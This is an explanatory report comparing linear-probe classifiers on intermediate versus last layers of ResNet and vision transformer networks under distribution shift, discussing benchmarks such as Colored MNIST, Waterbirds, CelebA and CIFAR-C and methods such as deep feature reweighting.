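# Why intermediate layers of image networks can beat the last layer for classification under distribution shift

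## Distribution shift, network layers and linear probes

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and today it is nearly always a neural network. The network is made of layers, each of which turns a set of numbers into a new set, called its features. A simple linear classifier then uses the last layer's features to pick a class. This works well when new pictures resemble the training set, but less well when they differ, for example because the camera is worse, the backgrounds are new, or a kind of person who was rare in the training set is now common. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Under some shifts, a linear classifier on an earlier layer is more accurate than one on the last layer, sometimes by a large margin.

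Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, compared layers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. They took networks already trained on these portraits, left them unchanged, and fitted new linear classifiers to their layers using the original training images. They scored each classifier on the group of people for which it was least accurate. The classifier on the last layer's features got 56.0% of its worst group right, and the one on the best earlier layer got 82.0%. Neither was trained on shifted images, although Uselis and Oh used a separate labelled set to choose the best earlier layer. Since both classifiers are linear and share the same network and training images, the difference must come from the features.

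### How a network turns an image into features

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two network designs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of them, the residual network, or ResNet. A ResNet is a convolutional network, so its layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. This gives a grid of positions with one channel per filter. A few such layers make up a block, which adds its result to its input *x* and so outputs *F*(*x*) + *x*, where *F* is the function the block has learned. Each block therefore has to learn only a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

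The blocks form four stages. From one stage to the next, the grid halves in height and width while the number of channels doubles. In ResNet-50, a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 56-by-56 grid with 256 channels after the first stage and a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels after the fourth. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, and the final linear classifier takes the resulting 2,048 numbers as input.

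The "50" in ResNet-50 is the number of layers with their own weights, meaning all the convolutions on the main path plus the final classifier. Uselis and Oh instead divide a ResNet into eight layers: an opening convolution, a normalisation step, a pooling step, the four stages and the final averaging. Their layer 5 is thus the output of the second stage in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Layer 8 appears to be just layer 7 averaged over positions, which fits the feature counts in the ResNet-18 they use for small images, where layer 7 has 2,048 features and layer 8 has 512. If so, a finding that layer 7 beats layer 8 would reflect what the averaging removes rather than the effect of a further stage of processing.

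The vision transformer, or ViT, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), has no such stages. It cuts the image into square patches and uses a learned linear map to turn each patch into a vector. The patches are often 16 by 16 pixels, in which case an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 vectors. The network adds a code for each patch's position and puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. A stack of blocks then updates all the vectors. In each block, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a small feedforward network processes each vector separately. The block adds each step's output to that step's input, much as a ResNet block does, and the running total is called the residual stream. Its width is the same at every depth. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper, has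 12 blocks and 768 numbers per vector. After the last block, the network normalises the class token and passes it to the final classifier. Most authors count one ViT block as one layer.

Strictly speaking, the last layer is the final linear classifier, so many papers call its input features "penultimate-layer" features. In this report, "last-layer features" means these inputs, such as the 2,048 averaged channels of a ResNet-50 or the normalised class token of a ViT. An intermediate layer is any layer before the one that produces them.

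### Four kinds of shift

Uselis and Oh group their test sets by what changes between training and use. They call the third kind in the table "input noise" and the fourth "natural image", though "corruption" and "style" are plainer names.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | How the label depends on the image | A digit's colour predicts its label in training but not afterwards | Colored MNIST |
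| Subpopulation | The shares of different groups | Waterbirds over land are rare in training and common later | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiCelebA |
| Corruption | The quality of the image | A clean photograph gains blur or noise | CIFAR-10C, CIFAR-100C |
| Style | The manner of depiction | A silhouette replaces a photograph | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, cue-conflict, silhouette |

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether each digit is at least 5. Some training labels are deliberately flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label imperfectly, and the digits are coloured so that colour predicts it better. In the test set, colour doesn't help predict the label. The images look alike in both sets, and only the link between image and label changes. Colour is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift.

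Subpopulation shifts also involve spurious cues, but these cues hold for most of the training images and fail for a minority. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that the four combinations of bird and background have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. In CelebA the cue is gender. Women make up 94% of the people labeled "blond", and blond men make up 1% of the data. MultiCelebA has several such cues at once.

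CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C contain small photographs from two standard datasets, with 10 and 100 classes, degraded in 19 ways, including blur, fog and several kinds of noise. Uselis and Oh used only the strongest of the five available severities. The style datasets test networks trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The cue-conflict images give one object the surface texture of another. People usually classify these images by shape, but Kirichenko and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 does so in only 21.4% of such conflicts. ImageNet-A fits the label "style" loosely, since it contains ordinary photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

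A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a small group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 portraits in roughly CelebA's proportions: 440 women who are not blond, 140 blond women, 410 men who are not blond and 10 blond men. A classifier gets everyone in the two non-blond groups right, along with 130 of the blond women and 4 of the blond men. Its overall accuracy is 98.4%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies, is 40%. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar gap for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CelebA, which averaged 95.3% with the groups weighted by their share of the training data but scored 46.9% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is the standard measure for subpopulation shifts, and the figures of 56.0% and 82.0% are worst-group accuracies.

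### Two questions called OOD generalisation

Researchers call shifted data "out-of-distribution", or OOD, and use "OOD generalisation" for two problems. In one, the classes stay the same but the conditions change. For example, a network that has learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds must still do so when the backgrounds no longer match the birds. Uselis and Oh study this problem and distinguish it from generalising across datasets or tasks.

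In the other problem, the dataset is new, often with new classes. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, froze a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained new classifiers on its layers for datasets such as Flowers102 and Pets. These classifiers were trained on labelled images from the new dataset, so only the features had to transfer. When a classifier is trained only on unshifted images, the boundary it draws between the classes also has to work on the shifted ones, which is harder. A layer may still separate waterbirds from landbirds on unfamiliar backgrounds, but along a different boundary, so a classifier trained on those images can succeed where the original fails. Results on one problem are therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

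Both problems differ from OOD detection, the task of flagging an image as unusual. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) also found useful signals for that task in intermediate layers.

### Linear probes

Researchers can compare layers using linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the features of a single layer while the network stays frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed it as a diagnostic tool. If *h* is the vector of features at some layer, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Each class's score is a weighted sum of the features plus an offset, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. This is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a bad result is more likely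 to reflect the features than a failed fit.

Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one after each of its 16 residual blocks. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell to 88% after the first stage, 76% after the second, 51% after the third and 31% after the last block. It rose from one probe to the next only once, by one percentage point. The steady decline surprised them, because training directly pushes only the final features to be linearly separable.

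Alain and Bengio also pointed out an apparent contradiction. The probes kept improving with depth, even though each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone and so cannot contain more information about the original image. Formally, if *Y* depends on *X* and *Z* depends only on *Y*, then *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*), where *I* is the mutual information between two quantities. They concluded that depth makes information easier to use without adding any. The inequality also matters for shifted data, because no classifier can recover information that an earlier layer has discarded. Discarding it may not hurt performance on the training task. Whether late layers discard information needed to classify shifted images depends on how they compress their input.

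Uselis and Oh also found that accuracy rose with depth on unshifted data, in the same networks whose accuracy under shift often peaked at an earlier layer. But Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that Alain and Bengio tested convolutional networks on the task those networks had learned. The best layer for one task need not be the best for others.

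### The case for the last layer

In 2022 three papers argued that the last layer's features are good enough for shifted data and that the classifier on top is at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues supported this with the Waterbirds dataset. A network trained on the standard images, in which 95% of backgrounds match the bird, reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the standard test set and 93.7% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. With the same change, a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had clearly learned to recognise the birds, but the final classifier gave the background too much weight.

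Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), discards the final classifier and fits a new one on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. The worst-group results were close to those of group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues found a limit using artificial images that put a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new classifier could no longer reliably identify the vehicle from the features.

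Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training methods designed for robustness produce better features. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 68.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO gave 90.6%. After the last layer was refitted, ordinary training gave 91.1% and group DRO gave 90%. Across their datasets, which included satellite images, chest X-rays and text, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training after refitting. These methods therefore seem to help mostly by better weighting features that ordinary training also learns.

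Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested a different shift, to a visual domain the network had not seen. They trained a ResNet-50 on some domains, froze it, and then "cheated" by fitting the final classifier on images from the target domain too. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It usually came close to that of a network trained on every domain from the start, though a gap of about 5 points remained on a few domains. The same procedure did not work well on features from the network before it was trained on these domains, so the number of features alone cannot explain the result.

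All of this depends on having labelled images from outside the training distribution. Uselis and Oh's 56.0% on CelebA comes from networks released by Kirichenko and colleagues, with the last layer refitted on the original unbalanced images. Refitting the same layer on a balanced set gives about 88%. The two results are compatible, and the 82.0% from an earlier layer is still below the last layer's 88% with balanced data.

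Later tests of DFR have been less favourable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to images, including medical ones, and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that DFR's performance on Colored MNIST drops substantially when the make-up of the minority group changes. The original results also don't show that the last layer keeps at least as much useful information as earlier layers. DFR matched the best robust methods of 2022, which shows that the last layer keeps a good deal, but the main comparisons in the three papers did not include a classifier on an earlier layer.

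## How a classifier is trained on an intermediate layer

The three 2022 papers refitted the classifier on the last layer's features. Uselis and Oh do the same at every depth and call each result an intermediate layer classifier (ILC). An ILC is an ordinary linear probe, but it is used to make predictions in place of the network's own classifier rather than as a diagnostic tool.

### The procedure

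Write the network as a chain of *L* functions, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>L</sub>, where *f*<sub>L</sub> is the final linear classifier. Running an image *x* through the first *l* of them gives the features **r**<sub>l</sub>(*x*), a vector of *d*<sub>l</sub> numbers. The classifier at layer *l* is

ILC<sub>l</sub>(*x*) = **W**<sub>l</sub> **r**<sub>l</sub>(*x*) + **b**<sub>l</sub>

The matrix **W**<sub>l</sub> has a row for each class and a column for each feature, and **b**<sub>l</sub> holds one offset per class. The outputs are the class scores, or logits. When *l* = *L* − 1, the formula describes last-layer retraining. The ResNets have eight layers before the final classifier, so *L* is 9 and the last-layer features come from layer 8.

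The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Run the probe's training images through it and take the features at every layer.
3. Fit **W**<sub>l</sub> and **b**<sub>l</sub> at each layer by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, averaged over the images.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on a validation set and choose the best layer.
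5. Discard all the layers above it.

The pseudocode in Uselis and Oh minimises the sum of the losses from all the layers' probes. Because the network is frozen and each probe's weights appear in only one term of the sum, every probe learns exactly what it would have learned alone. Training them together lets one pass through the network supply the features for all of them.

In step 4, Uselis and Oh exclude layer 8, the last layer, from the candidates to keep their method distinct from last-layer retraining. Their "best layer" is therefore the best of the earlier layers, and it can be less accurate than the last one. In practice, there is no reason to exclude layer 8.

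To classify a new image, the shortened network computes the features at the chosen layer, multiplies them by one matrix and outputs the class with the highest score. Stopping a ResNet-18 at layer 7 saves almost no computation, because it removes only the averaging step and the old classifier. Stopping at layer 6 saves more, because it also removes the fourth stage, which has about three quarters of the network's weights and does about a quarter of its arithmetic.

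The probe is small. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 2,048 features at layer 7, so a probe for the ten classes needs 20,480 weights and 10 offsets. At layer 8, with 512 features, it needs 5,120 weights and 10 offsets.

### Data and training settings

Uselis and Oh distinguish two settings by the images used to train the probe. In the zero-shot setting, the probe is trained on the same unshifted images as the network. In the few-shot setting, it is trained on labelled shifted images, either all those available or only a fraction π of them.

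| Setting | Network training | Probe training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Unshifted images | The same unshifted images | Labelled shifted images | Other shifted images |
| Few-shot, all data | Unshifted images | All shifted images set aside for probes | The test images themselves | Shifted images |
| Few-shot, limited data | Unshifted images | A fraction π of the shifted images set aside for probes | The remaining fraction, 1 − π | Other shifted images |

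Both the few-shot and zero-shot settings use more data than their names suggest. "Few-shot" usually means a handful of examples, but on CIFAR-10C the probe can use half of the 10,000 images available for each corruption. The zero-shot setting needs labelled shifted images to choose the layer. When those are the same images used for testing, the choice is an oracle selection, and the result is an upper bound on what a real user could achieve. This also applies to the zero-shot results on the ImageNet variants, because Uselis and Oh considered those datasets too small to split.

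For Colored MNIST and the corrupted CIFAR images, Uselis and Oh split the shifted test set in half, training the probe on one half and testing it on the other. They run each corruption as a separate experiment, so a few-shot probe trained on foggy images is tested on other foggy images. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA come with a held-out set. For the few-shot probes, they shrink every group in this set to the size of the smallest, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for deep feature reweighting. Uselis and Oh train the zero-shot probes on the original unbalanced training images, without group information.

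Uselis and Oh train every probe for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They try learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. They also try several strengths of L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and so pushes many weights towards zero. They use strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 in the zero-shot setting, and add 0.0001 in the few-shot setting. This gives nine or twelve combinations per layer, and they compare layers using the best combination for each. They run every experiment at least three times, varying the network seed, the probe's starting weights or the data split, depending on the setting.

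### Turning features into a vector

A linear classifier takes a vector as input, but a convolutional layer produces a grid with many channels at each position. Uselis and Oh flatten the grid, treating each channel at each position as a separate feature. Layer 7 of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 512 channels on a 2-by-2 grid, so flattening gives 2,048 features. The common alternative is to average each channel over its positions, which would leave 512 features.

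This choice matters most for comparing layers 7 and 8. If layer 8 is layer 7 averaged over its four positions, then any linear classifier on layer 8 has an exact equivalent on layer 7, which gives each position a quarter of the channel's weight. A classifier on layer 7 can also weight the positions unequally.

Flattening takes more memory and computation for larger images. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, a ResNet-50 has 100,352 features at layer 7 and 401,408 at layer 5. The Waterbirds training set has only 4,795 images. With so many more features than images, many linear classifiers usually fit the training set perfectly, even though the training problem is convex. The optimiser, the number of epochs and the penalty determine which one training reaches, so they can affect accuracy on shifted images.

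Alain and Bengio had the same problem with Inception v3, a convolutional network whose first layers have a few million features each. A single probe could take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. They also warned that a probe with too many features may overfit. For Inception v3 they kept a fixed random subset of the features, and for ResNet-50 they pooled each channel over its positions. The probe after the first stage of ResNet-50 therefore had only 256 features to separate 1,000 classes, which probably explains part of its 88% error.

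*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) measured the effect of such reductions in two ResNet-18s, one trained on 32-pixel images and one on 224-pixel images. The probes were trained on feature grids shrunk to between one and seven positions per side, either by averaging or by keeping only some positions. Stronger reduction lowered accuracy throughout the network, especially in early layers. This is expected because an early feature describes a small patch of the image, and averaging mixes patches with different content. Averaging preserved the shape of the layer profile, the curve of accuracy against depth, better than dropping positions did. The final method averaged the features down to a 4-by-4 grid and fitted the probe to all 16 positions.

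These measurements used unshifted images, but they suggest that flattening gives early layers a relative advantage. Uselis and Oh argued that the larger number of features alone does not explain their gains, since accuracy on unshifted images is usually highest at the last layer, which has the fewest features. They also reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 features with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and repeated the few-shot experiment on CIFAR-10C.

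| Layer | Channels and grid | Features | Weights and offsets in the probe | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 on 8 × 8 | 8,192 | 81,930 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 256 on 4 × 4 | 4,096 | 40,970 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 512 on 2 × 2 | 2,048 | 20,490 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512, averaged | 512 | 5,130 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 remains the best, 4.7 percentage points ahead of layer 8 with the same number of features, so the number of features can't explain its advantage. The advantage could also come from information about position, because PCA combines the flattened features in ways that can still distinguish one part of the image from another, which the averages at layer 8 cannot. Measuring how much of the gain depends on position would require averaging the earlier layers as well, but Uselis and Oh didn't pool them in any experiment.

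In a vision transformer, the usual input to a probe is the class token. Odonnat and colleagues take it from each layer of their ViT-Base and fit a logistic regression, which is the same linear classifier. They fit it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. Uselis and Oh are less clear about what their transformer probes take as input. They write that they flatten the features in all experiments, but they list extracting the class token as a separate step after the last block. Their ViT for CIFAR-10 has 384 numbers per vector and, judging by its patch size, 16 patches. A probe on the flattened output of a block, which includes the patches and the class token, would have 6,528 features, against 384 for the class token.

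Results also depend on where inside a block the features are taken. Most studies take them at the end, after the block has added its result to the residual stream. Across 270 pairs of models and datasets, Odonnat and colleagues gained up to 10 percentage points over the last layer's block output by choosing the best layer and the best point within it. Papers that take features from different points can therefore find different best layers for the same network, such as layer 6 and layer 10, without contradicting each other.

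### Colored MNIST from start to finish

Uselis and Oh illustrate the procedure on Colored MNIST, a dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning rules that hold across different environments. The labels indicate whether a digit is at least 5, but a quarter of them are flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the final label 75% of the time. The digits are red or green, and the colour agrees with the final label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other.

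Across two training sets of equal size, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average. When colour and shape indicate different labels, colour is right about 65% of the time. A network that minimises its training error should therefore follow the colour and ignore the digit. This strategy fails on the original test set, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that a network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. A network trained on grey versions of the digits scored 73.0% on the test images, close to 75%, the highest expected accuracy from shape alone.

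In Uselis and Oh's version, colour is useless at test time rather than reversed, so a classifier that uses only colour would score about 50% instead of 10%. They don't report what fraction of labels is flipped and mention flips only in the training data, so the 75% ceiling may not apply to their results.

The change also makes the few-shot setting more informative. With the original test distribution, a probe trained on shifted images could score about 90% by learning the colour rule in reverse, so we could not tell from its accuracy whether the layer still represents the digit. When colour does not predict the label, a probe can beat chance only by using shape.

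Uselis and Oh start with a ResNet-18 and a small ViT trained on the images in which colour predicts the label. They freeze both networks and train the probes on 2,000 images. In the zero-shot setting, these images have the same misleading colours as the networks' training set. In the few-shot setting, they come from the half of the shifted images reserved for probes, and the other half is the test set. They run the experiment with three random seeds.

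On shifted images, the ResNet-18 is most accurate at layer 6 and the ViT at layer 7, in both the zero-shot and few-shot settings. The gains over the last layer are 7 percentage points in the zero-shot setting and 12 in the few-shot setting. On unshifted images, the last layer is best in both networks. Layer 6 of the ResNet-18 is the output of the third stage, so the fourth stage lowers accuracy on shifted images even though it improves accuracy on the training distribution. A possible explanation is that the fourth stage makes colour easier to use and shape harder to use, since colour helps to classify unshifted images.

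Layer 6 is also the best layer for the zero-shot probe, which is more surprising because that probe is trained on images in which colour is the better cue. Its training therefore favours colour, as the network's does. Its higher accuracy under shift means that it still makes better use of shape than a probe on the last layer does. This may be because shape and colour are closer in strength at layer 6, so a probe with a limited number of training images and a penalty on its weights uses both.

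The ViT result is weaker evidence for intermediate layers than it seems from the layer number. Uselis and Oh list the parts of this network as an embedding step, five transformer blocks, the extraction of the class token and a final normalisation. If they number the layers in that order, the best probe, at layer 7, uses the class token after all five blocks, which differs from the last-layer features only by the normalisation.

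## Accuracy by layer when labelled shifted images are available

When many labelled shifted images are available to train a probe, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet usually beats the last layer, by a tenth of a percentage point to nearly 17 points. In a vision transformer the difference is at most 1.3 points. Uselis and Oh found this by training a probe at every layer on all the shifted images set aside for probes. With that many examples, a low score should mostly reflect the layer's features rather than a shortage of data. The table gives the lead of the best intermediate layer over the last layer, in percentage points.

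| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (worst group) | +6.3 | not reported |

One figure is negative because Uselis and Oh exclude the last layer when choosing the best layer. They chose it by its accuracy on the test images (an oracle selection), which slightly favours the intermediate layers because there are several of them and only one last layer. The advantage from chance should be small on the CIFAR datasets, where each probe is tested on 5,000 images per corruption. It could be larger on MultiCelebA, where the score depends on a single group.

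The ResNet-18's leads on CIFAR are also smaller in another of their experiments, which lists each layer's average accuracy. There the best layer beats the last by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10C and by 1.0 on CIFAR-100C. The difference may arise because choosing a separate layer for each corruption would give a bigger lead than using one layer for all 19. However, the ViT's figures agree in both experiments, so the cause isn't clear.

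The difference between the ResNet-18 and ViT columns matters more than these details. Both networks had the same shifted images and the same kind of probe, yet on Colored MNIST the ResNet-18 gained 16.8 points and the ViT only 1.1. With plentiful data, the evidence for using intermediate layers therefore comes mainly from ResNets, and even for them it is weak on CIFAR-100C.

### When shifted images are scarce

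Few users have thousands of labelled images from the conditions they will face, so Uselis and Oh repeated the experiment with only a fraction of the shifted images for training. With at most 3% of those images, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet had higher worst-group accuracy than the last layer, by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. Every group is limited to the size of the smallest, so 3% leaves very few images per group.

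However, Uselis and Oh used the other 97%, with their labels, to choose the layer, the learning rate and the penalty. They chose the last-layer probe's learning rate and penalty in the same way, but did not have to choose a layer for it. Someone with only the 3% would have to choose the layer with almost no data, and could easily choose a worse one. The 27-point gain therefore depends on having already found the right layer.

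ViTs follow the same pattern, according to Uselis and Oh, with a less pronounced advantage for the intermediate layers.

### Comparison with DFR and multi-objective training

Uselis and Oh also compared their classifiers with deep feature reweighting (DFR) and multi-objective optimisation (MOO). MOO, which Kim, Kang and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats removing several spurious cues as a multi-task problem. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

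| Dataset | Share of balanced data used for training | DFR | MOO | Best intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75% | 92.2 ± 0.8 | – | 93.0 ± 0.8 |
| Waterbirds | 100% | 92.9 ± 0.5 | – | 93.0 ± 0.4 |
| CelebA | 54% | 87.9 ± 1.0 | – | 89.2 ± 0.4 |
| CelebA | 100% | 88.6 ± 0.4 | – | 89.7 ± 0.6 |
| MultiCelebA | 20% | 73.9 ± 0.2 | – | 79.0 ± 0.4 |
| MultiCelebA | 100% | 76.4 ± 0.2 | 77.9 ± 0.2 | 79.6 ± 0.2 |

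In the rows with 100% of the data, Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the probes' training images, not the test images. This makes the comparison fairer than the oracle one.

On Waterbirds, the last layer is as good as any other. The intermediate layer's lead of 0.1 points is well within the margin of error, and in a separate layer-by-layer experiment the last layer scored 93.9%, against 94.0% for the layer before it. These results support the claim that ordinary training gives the last layer all the information needed for classification, which was based largely on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, however, the intermediate layer leads by about one point. The gap is clear only on MultiCelebA, which has several spurious cues at once. A linear probe on a frozen network also beats MOO there by 1.7 points.

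That gap is 3.2 points in this table but 6.3 points in the oracle experiment, so its size is uncertain. The intermediate layers can't explain the difference, because their best score is almost the same in the table (79.6%) and in the layer-by-layer experiment (79.5%, at layer 6). If the oracle comparison used the same runs as the layer-by-layer experiment, its last-layer probe scored only about 73%, compared with 76.4% for DFR in the table. The method of refitting the last layer would then change accuracy by about three points, as much as the intermediate layer's remaining advantage over DFR.

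On all three datasets with groups, the intermediate layers' lead over the last layer shrinks as the balanced set grows. It falls from 27.0 points to 5.1 and then 3.2 on MultiCelebA, and from 5.7 to 0.8 and then 0.1 on Waterbirds. The last layer thus seems to retain most of the information needed to classify the rare groups, but a probe needs more examples to use it.

On Colored MNIST and the corrupted images, by contrast, the intermediate layers' lead grew with more shifted images. With a quarter of them, the ResNet-18's intermediate layers led the last layer by 12 points on Colored MNIST, 3.6 on CIFAR-10C and 1.0 on CIFAR-100C. With all of them, the leads were 16.8, 6.3 and 1.6 points. Part of the increase may come from the oracle selection, which Uselis and Oh used only with the full data. But one would also expect the lead to grow if the last layer had lost information about these images,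 since more examples can't restore it.

### The number of features and non-linear probes

Earlier layers of a ResNet have more features, but this can't be the main reason layer 6 beat layer 8 on CIFAR-10C, since layer 6 kept most of its lead when Uselis and Oh reduced every layer to 512 features. The extra features mattered more at layer 5, whose lead over layer 8 fell from 4.4 points to 1.5.

On CIFAR-100C, layer 5 has the most features of the last four layers but by far the worst accuracy, 30.4% against 44.0% at layer 8. This is another reason to doubt that having more features makes a layer more accurate. A large number of features can even lower accuracy when each class has few training images.

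Alternatively, the last layer may hold the information in a form that no linear classifier can use. Uselis and Oh tested this by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. They trained it on the same shifted images from three random starting points. Each cell of the table gives the linear probe's accuracy, then the non-linear probe's, in per cent.

| Layer | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10C | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100C | ViT, CIFAR-10C | ViT, CIFAR-100C |
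|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three before the last | 74.57 / 75.07 | 30.40 / 34.10 | 73.54 / 75.50 | 41.96 / 43.35 |
| Two before the last | 75.67 / 75.71 | 42.71 / 41.16 | 75.19 / 77.12 | 41.81 / 43.31 |
| One before the last | 70.75 / 71.27 | 45.01 / 45.83 | 76.04 / 77.07 | 47.46 / 47.82 |
| Last | 70.26 / 70.95 | 44.04 / 44.25 | 74.71 / 74.48 | 47.69 / 47.47 |

The non-linear probe gains at most 0.7 points on the last layer, and loses slightly in the ViT. On CIFAR-10C, the ResNet-18's best intermediate layer stays almost five points ahead. If the last layer held the missing information in non-linear form, this probe should have recovered some of it. The test isn't conclusive, because a probe trained on 5,000 images may fail to learn the right function, and Uselis and Oh note that the last-layer results varied considerably between runs.

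The non-linear probe makes a larger difference for the ViT. Accuracy at its intermediate layers improves by up to two points, so their lead over the last layer on CIFAR-10C doubles from 1.3 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100C, they go from 0.2 points behind the last layer to about a third of a point ahead. A linear classifier apparently can't extract some of the useful information in a ViT's earlier layers.

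Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vertical Fusion* that the gains in ViTs are small for a different reason, which is that a ViT spreads its useful information over many layers, so any single layer misses most of it. They trained a small non-linear probe at each of the 12 layers of DINOv2 ViT-B, a transformer trained on unlabelled images, for each of 16 ordinary classification datasets. Between 18% and 76% of the images that the last-layer probe got wrong were classified correctly by at least one earlier probe.

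These percentages overstate what a user could recover, because nobody knows in advance which probe will be correct. Chance also raises them when there are few classes. On a dataset of tissue images with two classes, the first layer's probe corrected 1,794 of the last layer's 4,202 errors, or 43%, but random guessing would have corrected about half. The lowest figure, 18% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is harder to attribute to chance. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained one classifier on all 12 layers together, it averaged 91.4% accuracy, against 89.5% for the best single layer. That supports their argument, although most of these datasets involve new classes or new kinds of image rather than a shift within one task.

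### Averaging over positions

Uselis and Oh found that layer 7 gave higher accuracy than layer 8 on every dataset where they compared ResNet layers. Since only the averaging step separates the two, this suggests that averaging lowers accuracy.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied this directly. They used images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is a spurious cue. To see which part a network relies on, they replaced the photograph with another and recorded how much the output changed, then did the same with the digit. If a network ignores the digit, the photograph accounts for 100% of the total change.

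This share was 69.9% for an ordinary network and 81.6% after DFR. Adding an extra layer before the new classifier raised it only to 83.0%, consistent with the weak results of non-linear probes on the last layer. Retraining the last convolution as well gave 85.7%. A network trained on images in which the digit predicted nothing reached 95.6%.

Chew and Wang trace the shortfall to the averaging step. Before averaging, a single channel often responds to both the photograph and the digit, but at different positions. Averaging merges the two responses into one number, so a classifier can no longer separate them. They replaced the averaging with a small attention module that computes a weight for each position from the image, and trained it together with the classifier on balanced data. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%.

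Chew and Wang's test images suit this explanation unusually well because the digit and the photograph never overlap. In a portrait, the cues for gender and hair colour are much closer together. The share also measures influence rather than accuracy, although they report that their method also beat DFR on six benchmarks.

A linear probe on layer 7, unlike the attention module, must weight positions the same way for every image. This may be why it gains almost nothing on Waterbirds, where the bird's position varies. Averaging also explains little on CIFAR-10C, where layer 7 beats layer 8 by only 0.5 points and layer 6 beats layer 8 by 5.4. But on CIFAR-100C, layer 7 is the best layer, so the ResNet-18's whole advantage there could come from skipping the average.

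### How the last layer is refitted

A poorly fitted probe can make the last layer look worse than it is. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of training a probe favours some features over others, regardless of how well they predict the label.

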